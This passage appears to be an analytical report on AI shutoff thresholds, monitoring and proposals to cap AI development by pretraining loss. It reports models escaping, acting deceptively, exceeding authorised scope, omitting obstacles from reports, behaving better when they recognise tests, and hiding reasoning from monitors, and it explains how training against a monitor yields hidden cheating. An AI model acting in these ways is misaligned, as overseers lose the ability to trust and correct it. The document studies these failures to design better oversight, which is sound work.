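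Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, refers to a pause in training and testing in September, after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". The September pause is therefore different from the two-week pause described on 18 August. The failed kill switch also shows that an operator has to test the shutoff action as well as the metric, because a timely alarm is little use if the system keeps running.

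OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping to its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

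These were failures of conduct, so a threshold based only on dangerous abilities could have missed them. A model's predecessor is a convenient baseline, but that baseline can drift. If a developer accepts each model that breaks its limits in at most half a percentage point more tasks than the last one, the rate can rise by 2.5 points over five releases without any model failing the comparison. Setting a fixed maximum rate alongside the comparison would prevent this.

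OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

### When a model recognises a test

The improvement in workplace tasks is hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores can improve while its ordinary behaviour stays the same.

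Suppose a model takes improper actions in 4% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises a share q of its tests, the measured rate is

q × 1% + (1 − q) × 4%.

In an invented example, two versions of a model both take improper actions in 4% of ordinary tasks. Tests measure a rate of 3.4% for the earlier version, which recognises 20% of them as tests, and 1.9% for the later version, which recognises 70%. With a shutoff threshold of 2%, the developer would stop the earlier version and release the later one. The real effect on GPT-6.2 Astra's scores could be small.

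A model may behave more cautiously when it recognises a test even if it has no plan to deceive anyone, because its training may have included many artificial tasks that rewarded caution. A developer can't correct the measurement just by excluding the tests that the model seemed to recognise. The remaining tests may differ in difficulty or subject, and the model may have recognised some of them without writing that it had.

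The Preparedness Framework covers a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs significantly differently on evaluations than under real conditions. OpenAI lists it as a subject for research and suggests either testing in a way that overcomes it or using a conservative upper limit on what the model could do. The company also treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower limit on the model's capabilities, since later techniques may reveal more. A cautious developer would similarly assume that the true rate of improper actions is higher than the measured rate, but to decide how much higher, it would need to estimate q and the gap in behaviour.

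Monitoring can help, since it covers ordinary use as well as tests, but it relies heavily on what models write down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

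Pachocki had reached a similar view in September. He gives three causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise; they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning process; and improvements in pretraining let them do more without writing out any reasoning. He still considers chain-of-thought monitoring critical and hopes to strengthen it by combining it with detectors that read a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more.

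### Training against a monitor

When a developer finds bad behaviour in a model's reasoning, the obvious remedy is to penalise that reasoning during training. The risk is that the model can avoid the penalty by continuing the behaviour and no longer writing about it. A penalty based on the monitor's reading does not distinguish this from stopping the behaviour.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its training tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 9% of all tasks. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags, and the flag rate falls to 1%.

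| | Tasks with cheating | Share of cheating the monitor catches | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Afterwards, if the model cheats less | 1.1% | 90% | 1% |
| Afterwards, if its reasoning reveals less | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The developer sees only the last column. In the bottom row, undetected cheating has risen from 1% of tasks to 9%, and a shutoff rule based on flags is much less likely to fire. This is Goodhart's law in a safety system. The loss is hard to reverse because the developer has also weakened the tool that could have revealed it.

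OpenAI tries to avoid this by rewarding the results of a model's reasoning without grading the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. According to Pachocki, this was the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users. Showing it to customers would have put the company under pressure to make it presentable. Leaving the reasoning ungraded has become harder as models mix private reasoning with messages that somebody has to check.

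Even when the monitor is left out of the reward, a developer that tries 20 versions of a training method and keeps the one with the fewest flags has selected for a low reading, much as population-based training selected for recommenders that changed their users. OpenAI's new alignment training, which aims to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight, could have a similar effect, depending on which signals it uses to find that behaviour. One precaution is to keep a separate monitor, or a random sample of cases for human review, that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions. If this check's readings stay high while the main monitor's fall, the main monitor has probably got worse.

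### Who judges the threshold

OpenAI designs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, sets the standard for safeguards and can rewrite the framework. It also loses money when it pauses. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and if the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a simple exemption for competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

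To its credit, OpenAI delayed research, left its largest run on hold and cancelled a model that people expected within weeks, all while it was preparing for a stock market listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman explained the August measures by recalling that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety. Under a rule based on what the company feels, outsiders learn when it decides to stop but have no record of the cases in which it considered a pause and carried on, so the pauses alone cannot show how reliable its judgement is.

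Outsiders can sometimes provide information that the company has not. Condon reports that Transluce, an AI evaluator, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when it announced its second pause.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, and on 18 August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. The framework also provides for outside evaluations, but only when OpenAI considers deeper testing necessary and the evaluations are available and feasible. An organisation that tests a model on those terms can challenge OpenAI's interpretation of the results but cannot stop a training run.

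Pachocki goes further, calling for company policies to become widely mandated safety standards that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has also backed independent auditors and shared standards. In the essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on shared capability limits, possibly measured by how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

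## The proposal to cap AI development by pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea behind Altman and Brockman's shared limits eight days before their essay. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. This metric avoids many of the problems in the earlier cases because a model cannot change the text and is tested before reinforcement learning. Testing that early also leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable, which is one of Anthropic's main objections.

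### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. To measure its loss, testers take a text that was not in the training data and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. With N tokens and probabilities pᵢ,

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

For example, if a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is 1.15. The perplexity is about 3.2, which is equivalent to choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

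Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss. He sees a language model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can store likely tokens in short codes. If the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the same text takes 23% less space.

OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase. In its notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, *GPT 4.5* quotes them as calling the codebase a very good held-out text because they know it is "not out there", and as joking that a model is its loss on that code. The table gives some of OpenAI's published values. The more precise ones come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's reply. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, which are standard.

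| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be.

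### Limits tied to progress in monitoring

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. He also expects current alignment checks to get worse as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being trained or evaluated. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

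The proposal specifies a metric, an action and a type of restart condition, but leaves the industry to agree on the first threshold and the milestone. The restart condition has an advantage over the lender's in the opening section because a further fall in loss would not satisfy it. A shared milestone would also be harder for one company to rewrite than the Critical standard in OpenAI's framework. But developers would have to agree on how to show that a new monitor works, which is difficult when models can recognise tests.

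Governments have mostly used computing power as a trigger instead. Laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, because better algorithms get more from each operation. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects those improvements.

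There is also some evidence that loss tracks ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, and some abilities appeared only below a certain loss. However, the models all had the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), type of training data and architecture, none of which competing companies share.

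### Routes of influence that the metric closes

A model's predictions cannot change the next token in a fixed text, whereas in the hospital, credit and recommender cases the system's output changed what happened next or which outcomes anyone could see. In the notation of performative prediction, D(θ) is the same for every model and the sensitivity ε is 0. Selective labels are not a problem either, because testers know the correct token even when the model gives it a very low probability.

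Measuring loss before reinforcement learning also makes a model less likely to behave differently when tested. Up to that point, training has rewarded the model only for predicting text well, so little would have led it to hide its ability. The measurement also depends less on the testers' effort than Anthropic's early capability tests did, because calculating loss uses the model's probabilities directly, and OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce the loss.

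The people who train the model and choose the test can still influence the reading, as can any AI systems that help them.

### Routes that stay open

If some of the test text leaks into the training data, the model may memorise it. Suppose 5% of the test tokens have leaked and the model predicts them with a loss of 0.1, compared with 0.80 for the rest. The measured loss is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.765. With a limit of 0.78, the developer would have to stop training even though the model's loss on the unleaked text is still above the limit.

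Leakage therefore produces false alarms under a cap, and developers have good reason to prevent it. Before a cap exists, a developer may prefer a low loss because it suggests that its models are ahead. Once a cap applies, a high loss serves the developer better, so past readings may not show how the metric will behave in a shutoff rule. A subtler form of leakage can occur if earlier models wrote some of the test code. A new model that learned from their output may then predict that code unusually well without having seen the test itself.

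The tokeniser also affects the measured loss. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character text equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 200 for each. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing their losses per token directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit.

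Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both models, which removes this problem if both companies use the same text. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A shared test would need a text that no company had trained on, and probably an independent organisation to keep it secret. That organisation would also need access to each company's pretrained models.

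A developer can also change the measured loss through its choice of training data. If it leaves out much of the code that resembles the test and adds it in a later stage of training, the pretrained model will have a higher loss, but the finished model may be just as good. Either a person or AI agents that help design the training may make this choice. If a developer asks its agents for the best possible finished model with a pretraining loss above 0.70, they may find ways to keep the loss high, even if nobody asked them to game the limit. Pachocki considers loss a useful benchmark however much of the development process is automated. Loss is calculated the same way whether people or agents design the training, but as agents make more of the choices, it gets harder for people to tell what caused a given loss.

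### How quickly loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR two days after Pachocki published them. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

This change is striking because many people had thought pretraining was reaching its limits. In early 2025, for example, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* described growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) cites OpenAI's data as evidence that it is not.

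OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At the earlier rate of decline, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Developers who want a limit in this range may therefore have only weeks to agree on it.

However, ability may not have accelerated as much as the fall in loss. According to 机器之心, METR cautions that loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have not sped up as much. The relationship between the two measures is therefore unstable, and a developer cannot use the data from 2022 to 2025 to predict how much ability a given fall in loss will bring.

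Part of the change may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published values may not correct for that.

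The same post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because loss can show that a model has gone beyond earlier ones, but not whether it can do anything dangerous. The uncertainty can be a reason to set the limit early, but the developers who have to stop will want to know what danger they are avoiding.

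### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

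| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

With a limit of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.85 would not have stopped any OpenAI model before 2026, although reasoning models had arrived by then.

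Anthropic's newer models support the metric better than these examples do. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, four released and three internal.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
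| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

When the models are sorted by loss, only Opus 5.5 and the August model are out of order on the capability index. A loss limit of 0.235 would have stopped the two most capable models and none of the others. A cap on loss can therefore work well while developers use similar reinforcement learning methods, but fail when one of them finds a much better method. The cap would give every developer another reason to look for such a method.

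The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can easily make the loss look worse, an example of Goodhart's law. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually lower the loss by reducing the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. They could measure the loss before finishing this step and finish it later. They could also train the model on additional objectives, use a method such as text diffusion that does not aim to predict the next token, or leave differences in format between the training data and the test. According to Kaplan, none of these has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

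Such changes do a developer almost no commercial harm, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower a model's score on a capability index, by contrast, a developer has to make a worse product or deliberately misreport the result, and Kaplan thinks auditors are more likely to notice a false report. That is a good argument for measuring finished models. However, measuring them has two weaknesses that a loss test largely avoids: a finished model can recognise a test and do badly on purpose, and its score depends more on how hard the testers try.

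### Whether a cap would push developers towards riskier training

The third drawback Kaplan raises is that developers under a cap might take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and put them through much more intensive reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. Some of the alignment incidents Anthropic recently reported were connected with faulty environments.

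In support, Kaplan gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that went through post-training (the stages after pretraining) at the same time. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This fits Anthropic's experience that stronger pretrained models generalise better from alignment training.

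This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests. More importantly, the four models differ mainly in the strength of their pretraining. A test of Kaplan's claim would compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and moderate reinforcement learning and the other with weaker pretraining and much more reinforcement learning, because a cap would lead developers to replace the first kind with the second.

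Kaplan accepts Pachocki's concern that stronger pretraining leaves monitors less written reasoning to read, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that stronger pretraining also produces better monitors, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be the greater risk.

Pachocki's limits would depend on other measurements as well as loss, so the two positions are closer than they appear. If these measurements included ability after reinforcement learning, developers could not escape the cap simply by moving work to a later stage. The disagreement matters most if the agreement sets a numerical limit only on loss.

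According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. If a developer stayed at a loss of 0.70 for six months while its research continued at the recent pace, its next model could jump to about 0.62 when the limit was lifted. That is well beyond the range in which Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities. Developers would therefore need to agree on the next limit before lifting the first. A company might also rush to finish a large run before a limit takes effect, much as traders sell before an expected trading halt.

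### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding three other kinds of evidence, according to 机器之心:

- a capability index for models that have finished training;
- internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring;
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to employees', would test the strongest internal models as well as released ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

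Using several measures would make it harder to escape a limit by changing one part of the training, but the developers would need a rule for combining them. If any one measure can stop development, each additional measure adds false alarms. If all of them have to agree, the rule will be as slow as the slowest measure. That is probably the estimate of research speed-up, which Anthropic has found hard to make.

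### Speed limits and compute caps

The wider debate is about whether and how to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

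This speed limit depends mainly on how much time has passed, which is much harder to influence than a test score. The law would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a developer could make many small improvements and avoid the wait each time. The proposal would separately let the government block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supports waiting periods but thinks these are too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or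 three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low. The estimates come from the group's own forecasting model and are very uncertain.

The group would rather limit the computing power available for research than wait for a capability threshold. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify everything they run, then publish the share of computing power used for each category after an independent audit. No more than 15% could go to work that makes AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year, but they expect that this delay alone would not be enough to prevent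 an AI takeover.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Developers, through a shared commitment |
| Kaplan | Loss, finished capability, evasion of monitors, research speed-up | Developers, with embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's speed limit | Days since a more capable model finished training | A government agency |
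| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing used to improve capabilities | Developers at first, with independent auditors; possibly regulators later |

The share of computing directly measures how much a developer devotes to capability research, so nobody needs to predict which abilities a model will have. But a developer can label capability research as safety work, and some research is both. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes an option meant to discourage this. At least 25% of computing would go to safety work whose code and results the company had to publish, with limited exceptions. Any capability advances hidden there would then also help its competitors. At least 70% would go to serving customers, and the government would adjust these minimums using a measure such as the Epoch index.

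They also describe the system they consider ideal, in which the government sets a maximum level of risk and independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year could still create a total risk of about 11%. They acknowledge that such assessments are subjective and need more preparation than a limit on computing.

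*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a related objection to letting development continue whenever a company can argue convincingly that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and there will be strong pressure to accept a weak one. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. A loss cap could make companies slow down earlier, but the decision to lift it would face the same pressure if the monitoring milestone were vague.

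A cap on loss would also need a way to check what a company had trained. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by using computers that nobody effectively monitors. A developer could evade a limit on loss in the same way, by accurately reporting a loss of 0.71 for one model while training another to a loss of 0.66 on computers that the auditors did not know about.

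## Setting a threshold when the readings may be biased

Whatever AI developers agree to measure, someone has to choose a threshold and decide what happens when a reading crosses it. As a small-scale example, a hypothetical travel insurer has an AI assistant that answers 1,000 customer questions a day about cover and claims. An answer is a harmful error if it costs the customer money, for example by persuading someone with a valid claim not to file it. The insurer wants a shutoff rule that keeps the rate of harmful errors below 2%.

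The easiest metric to collect is the share of answers that lead to a justified complaint. But the assistant can influence complaints, because it marks each answer either "confirmed" or "check with an adviser". A customer who sees "confirmed" on a wrong answer may never discover the error, and so never complain.

### Randomising the labels before launch

The insurer can't measure this influence by comparing complaint rates for the two labels in ordinary use, because the assistant attaches them to different kinds of questions. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random before launch. In a pilot, a computer would choose between the two labels with equal probability for each question. The two groups of questions would then be alike on average, so a significant difference in complaints would show that the label moves the metric.

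The number of cases needed in each group is about

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the complaint rates under the two labels, and χ² is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 2% and 1.2%, N is about 1,890. However, this is the size at which the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the difference about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the insurer needs about 3,900 cases in each group. Smaller effects quickly become impractical to detect. For rates of 2% and 1.8%, the formula gives about 35,800. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

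They also tried the method on records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. Using all the data, they found that position affected clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. In random samples of 100,000 cases, the method detected the men's effect, which was tiny, only 52% of the time. In the women's section, it falsely detected an effect about 4% of the time or less. There is no independent record of which section really had an effect, so these figures show how often a sample agrees with the full data, which is weaker evidence than a test against known answers.

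The method requires outcomes to arrive promptly, records to be correct and the effect to be similar for everyone. If "confirmed" raised the complaint rate from 2% to 2.8% for half of the customers and lowered it to 1.2% for the other half, the average would stay at 2% and the test would detect no effect. A positive result is therefore more informative to the insurer than a negative one.

Suppose the pilot covers 7,800 answers and finds complaint rates of 2% for "check" and 1.2% for "confirmed". The label clearly affects complaints, but complaint rates alone can't show whether "confirmed" prevents harm or makes customers less likely to report it. The insurer therefore has advisers recheck every answer, which also lets it compensate customers who got a wrong one. They find harmful errors in 2% of answers under either label. Customers complained about nearly all of the errors marked "check"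 but only about 60% of those marked "confirmed", so "confirmed" reduced complaints without reducing harm.

### Looking for feedback after launch

A short pilot cannot show how customers will behave after months of use. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, offer a test called CheckerBoard for detecting whether a model's predictions change the cases that arrive later. The insurer could use it as follows:

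1. Mark every answer about a small claim "confirmed" and every answer about a large claim "check".
2. After 1,000 questions, swap the labels, and keep swapping them at the same interval.
3. Record how the mix of questions changes within each period.
4. Test whether a type of question becomes more or less common depending on its label.

Outside trends, such as the start of the ski season, are unlikely to follow the swaps, so the method can usually separate feedback from other changes. A slow trend can still make it give a wrong result if cases drift from one group to the other within a period. In simulations without feedback, the false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%. At 20%, an insurer that ran the test every quarter would get at least one false detection in 59% of years.

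CheckerBoard also has trouble with rare outcomes. It missed the feedback that the researchers had added to a credit card dataset where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. They had to add the feedback themselves because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback of this kind. An ordinary detector that monitors for rising error failed in every scenario they tried, because feedback can make a model more accurate, as it did for the lender in the opening section.

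To use CheckerBoard, the insurer would have to give some customers the wrong label on purpose, and it would have to start early. Detection got worse as the ordinary model handled more cases, and there is no change left to detect once the data have settled at a stable point. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran their statistical test only once, after 100,000 cases, and running it continuously would require a correction for repeated testing. The randomised pilot is therefore a better basis for the insurer's threshold, and CheckerBoard is more useful for checking whether the mix of questions has started to change.

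### A margin for hidden harm

In use, the assistant might mark almost every answer "confirmed", so the complaint rate could understate harm by up to 40%. If L is the highest acceptable rate of harm and b is the largest possible understatement, the threshold for the reading is

L × (1 − b) = 2% × 0.6 = 1.2%.

This rule protects customers but will sometimes stop a sound system. Suppose a new version marks few answers "confirmed" and customers report every harmful error. The true rate and the reading are both 1.3%, so the rule shuts the assistant off even though it is well within its limit. The insurer can't make an exception, because a true rate of about 2.2% with 40% of the harm hidden would give the same reading. Any reading between 1.2% and 2% could come from an assistant within the limit or one over it.

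Noise also triggers shutoffs of sound versions. Even if the true rate is 1% and customers report everything, the weekly reading will exceed 1.2% by chance about twice a year. The 40% is uncertain too, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, because it comes from only 78 harmful errors marked "confirmed" in the pilot. A cautious insurer might assume that half the harm could be hidden and set the threshold at 1%, which would stop even more sound versions.

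### An audit that works like a bet

To narrow the ambiguous range, the insurer needs data that the assistant cannot influence. Each day, a separate computer picks 50 of the 1,000 answers at random. Auditors, who do not see the labels or any complaints, check these answers against the original records and contact customers where necessary. The assistant does not choose, summarise or grade the cases.

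The auditors want to check the results every day and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*). Anytime-valid tests solve this problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them as a form of betting.

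Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that 1% of answers are harmful errors, reinvesting everything after each case. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so no strategy can reliably make money. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the claim is probably false, and the gambler's wealth measures the evidence against it. When the alternative is a rate of 2%, the best bet has these payoffs:

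- a harmful error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.02/0.01, or 2;
- a harmless answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditors look, so the insurer sets the alarm at 20. For example, 16 harmful errors in 765 cases would bring the evidence to about 33 and trigger the alarm, whereas 15 would leave it at about 16.

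If the true rate is 2%, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per case. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 765 cases. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same guarantee can have a lower average. The actual average is nearer 830, because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. At 50 audits a day, that means a delay of about 17 days, during which the assistant makes about 330 harmful errors. Auditing 100 answers a day would halve both figures.

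| Harm rate in the audited cases | Average number of cases before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | probably no alarm (at most a 5% chance) |
| 1.5% | about 8,000 |
| 2% | about 830 |
| 4% | about 180 |

With this bet, any rate above about 1.44% eventually leads to an alarm, so the insurer will stop some versions that are within the 2% limit. It could test 2% against 3% instead. An alarm would then be strong evidence that the assistant had exceeded the limit, but even at a true rate of 3%, the alarm would take more than 1,350 cases on average. The original test of 1% against 2% makes sense if the insurer would rather stop a sound assistant than keep a harmful one running.

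The guarantee applies only to the data the auditors see. Suppose the true rate is 2%, but half the harmful errors are missing from the original records. The auditors then see a rate of 1%, and there is at least a 95% chance that the alarm will never go off. After 1,000 cases, the gambler would typically have about four cents left. Keeping the records out of the assistant's reach therefore matters more than choosing the best statistical test.

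A long healthy period causes a similar delay. If the assistant fails after 1,000 audited cases at a rate of 1%, the evidence has to rise from about 0.04, and the alarm takes about 1,600 more cases on average. A CUSUM like the hospital's avoids most of this delay, but it only limits how often false alarms happen and no longer guarantees a 95% chance of never having one.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a good warning should ignore harmless changes in the data. The insurer's audit does this. When questions about skiing become more common in winter, the evidence grows only if the assistant also makes more harmful errors.

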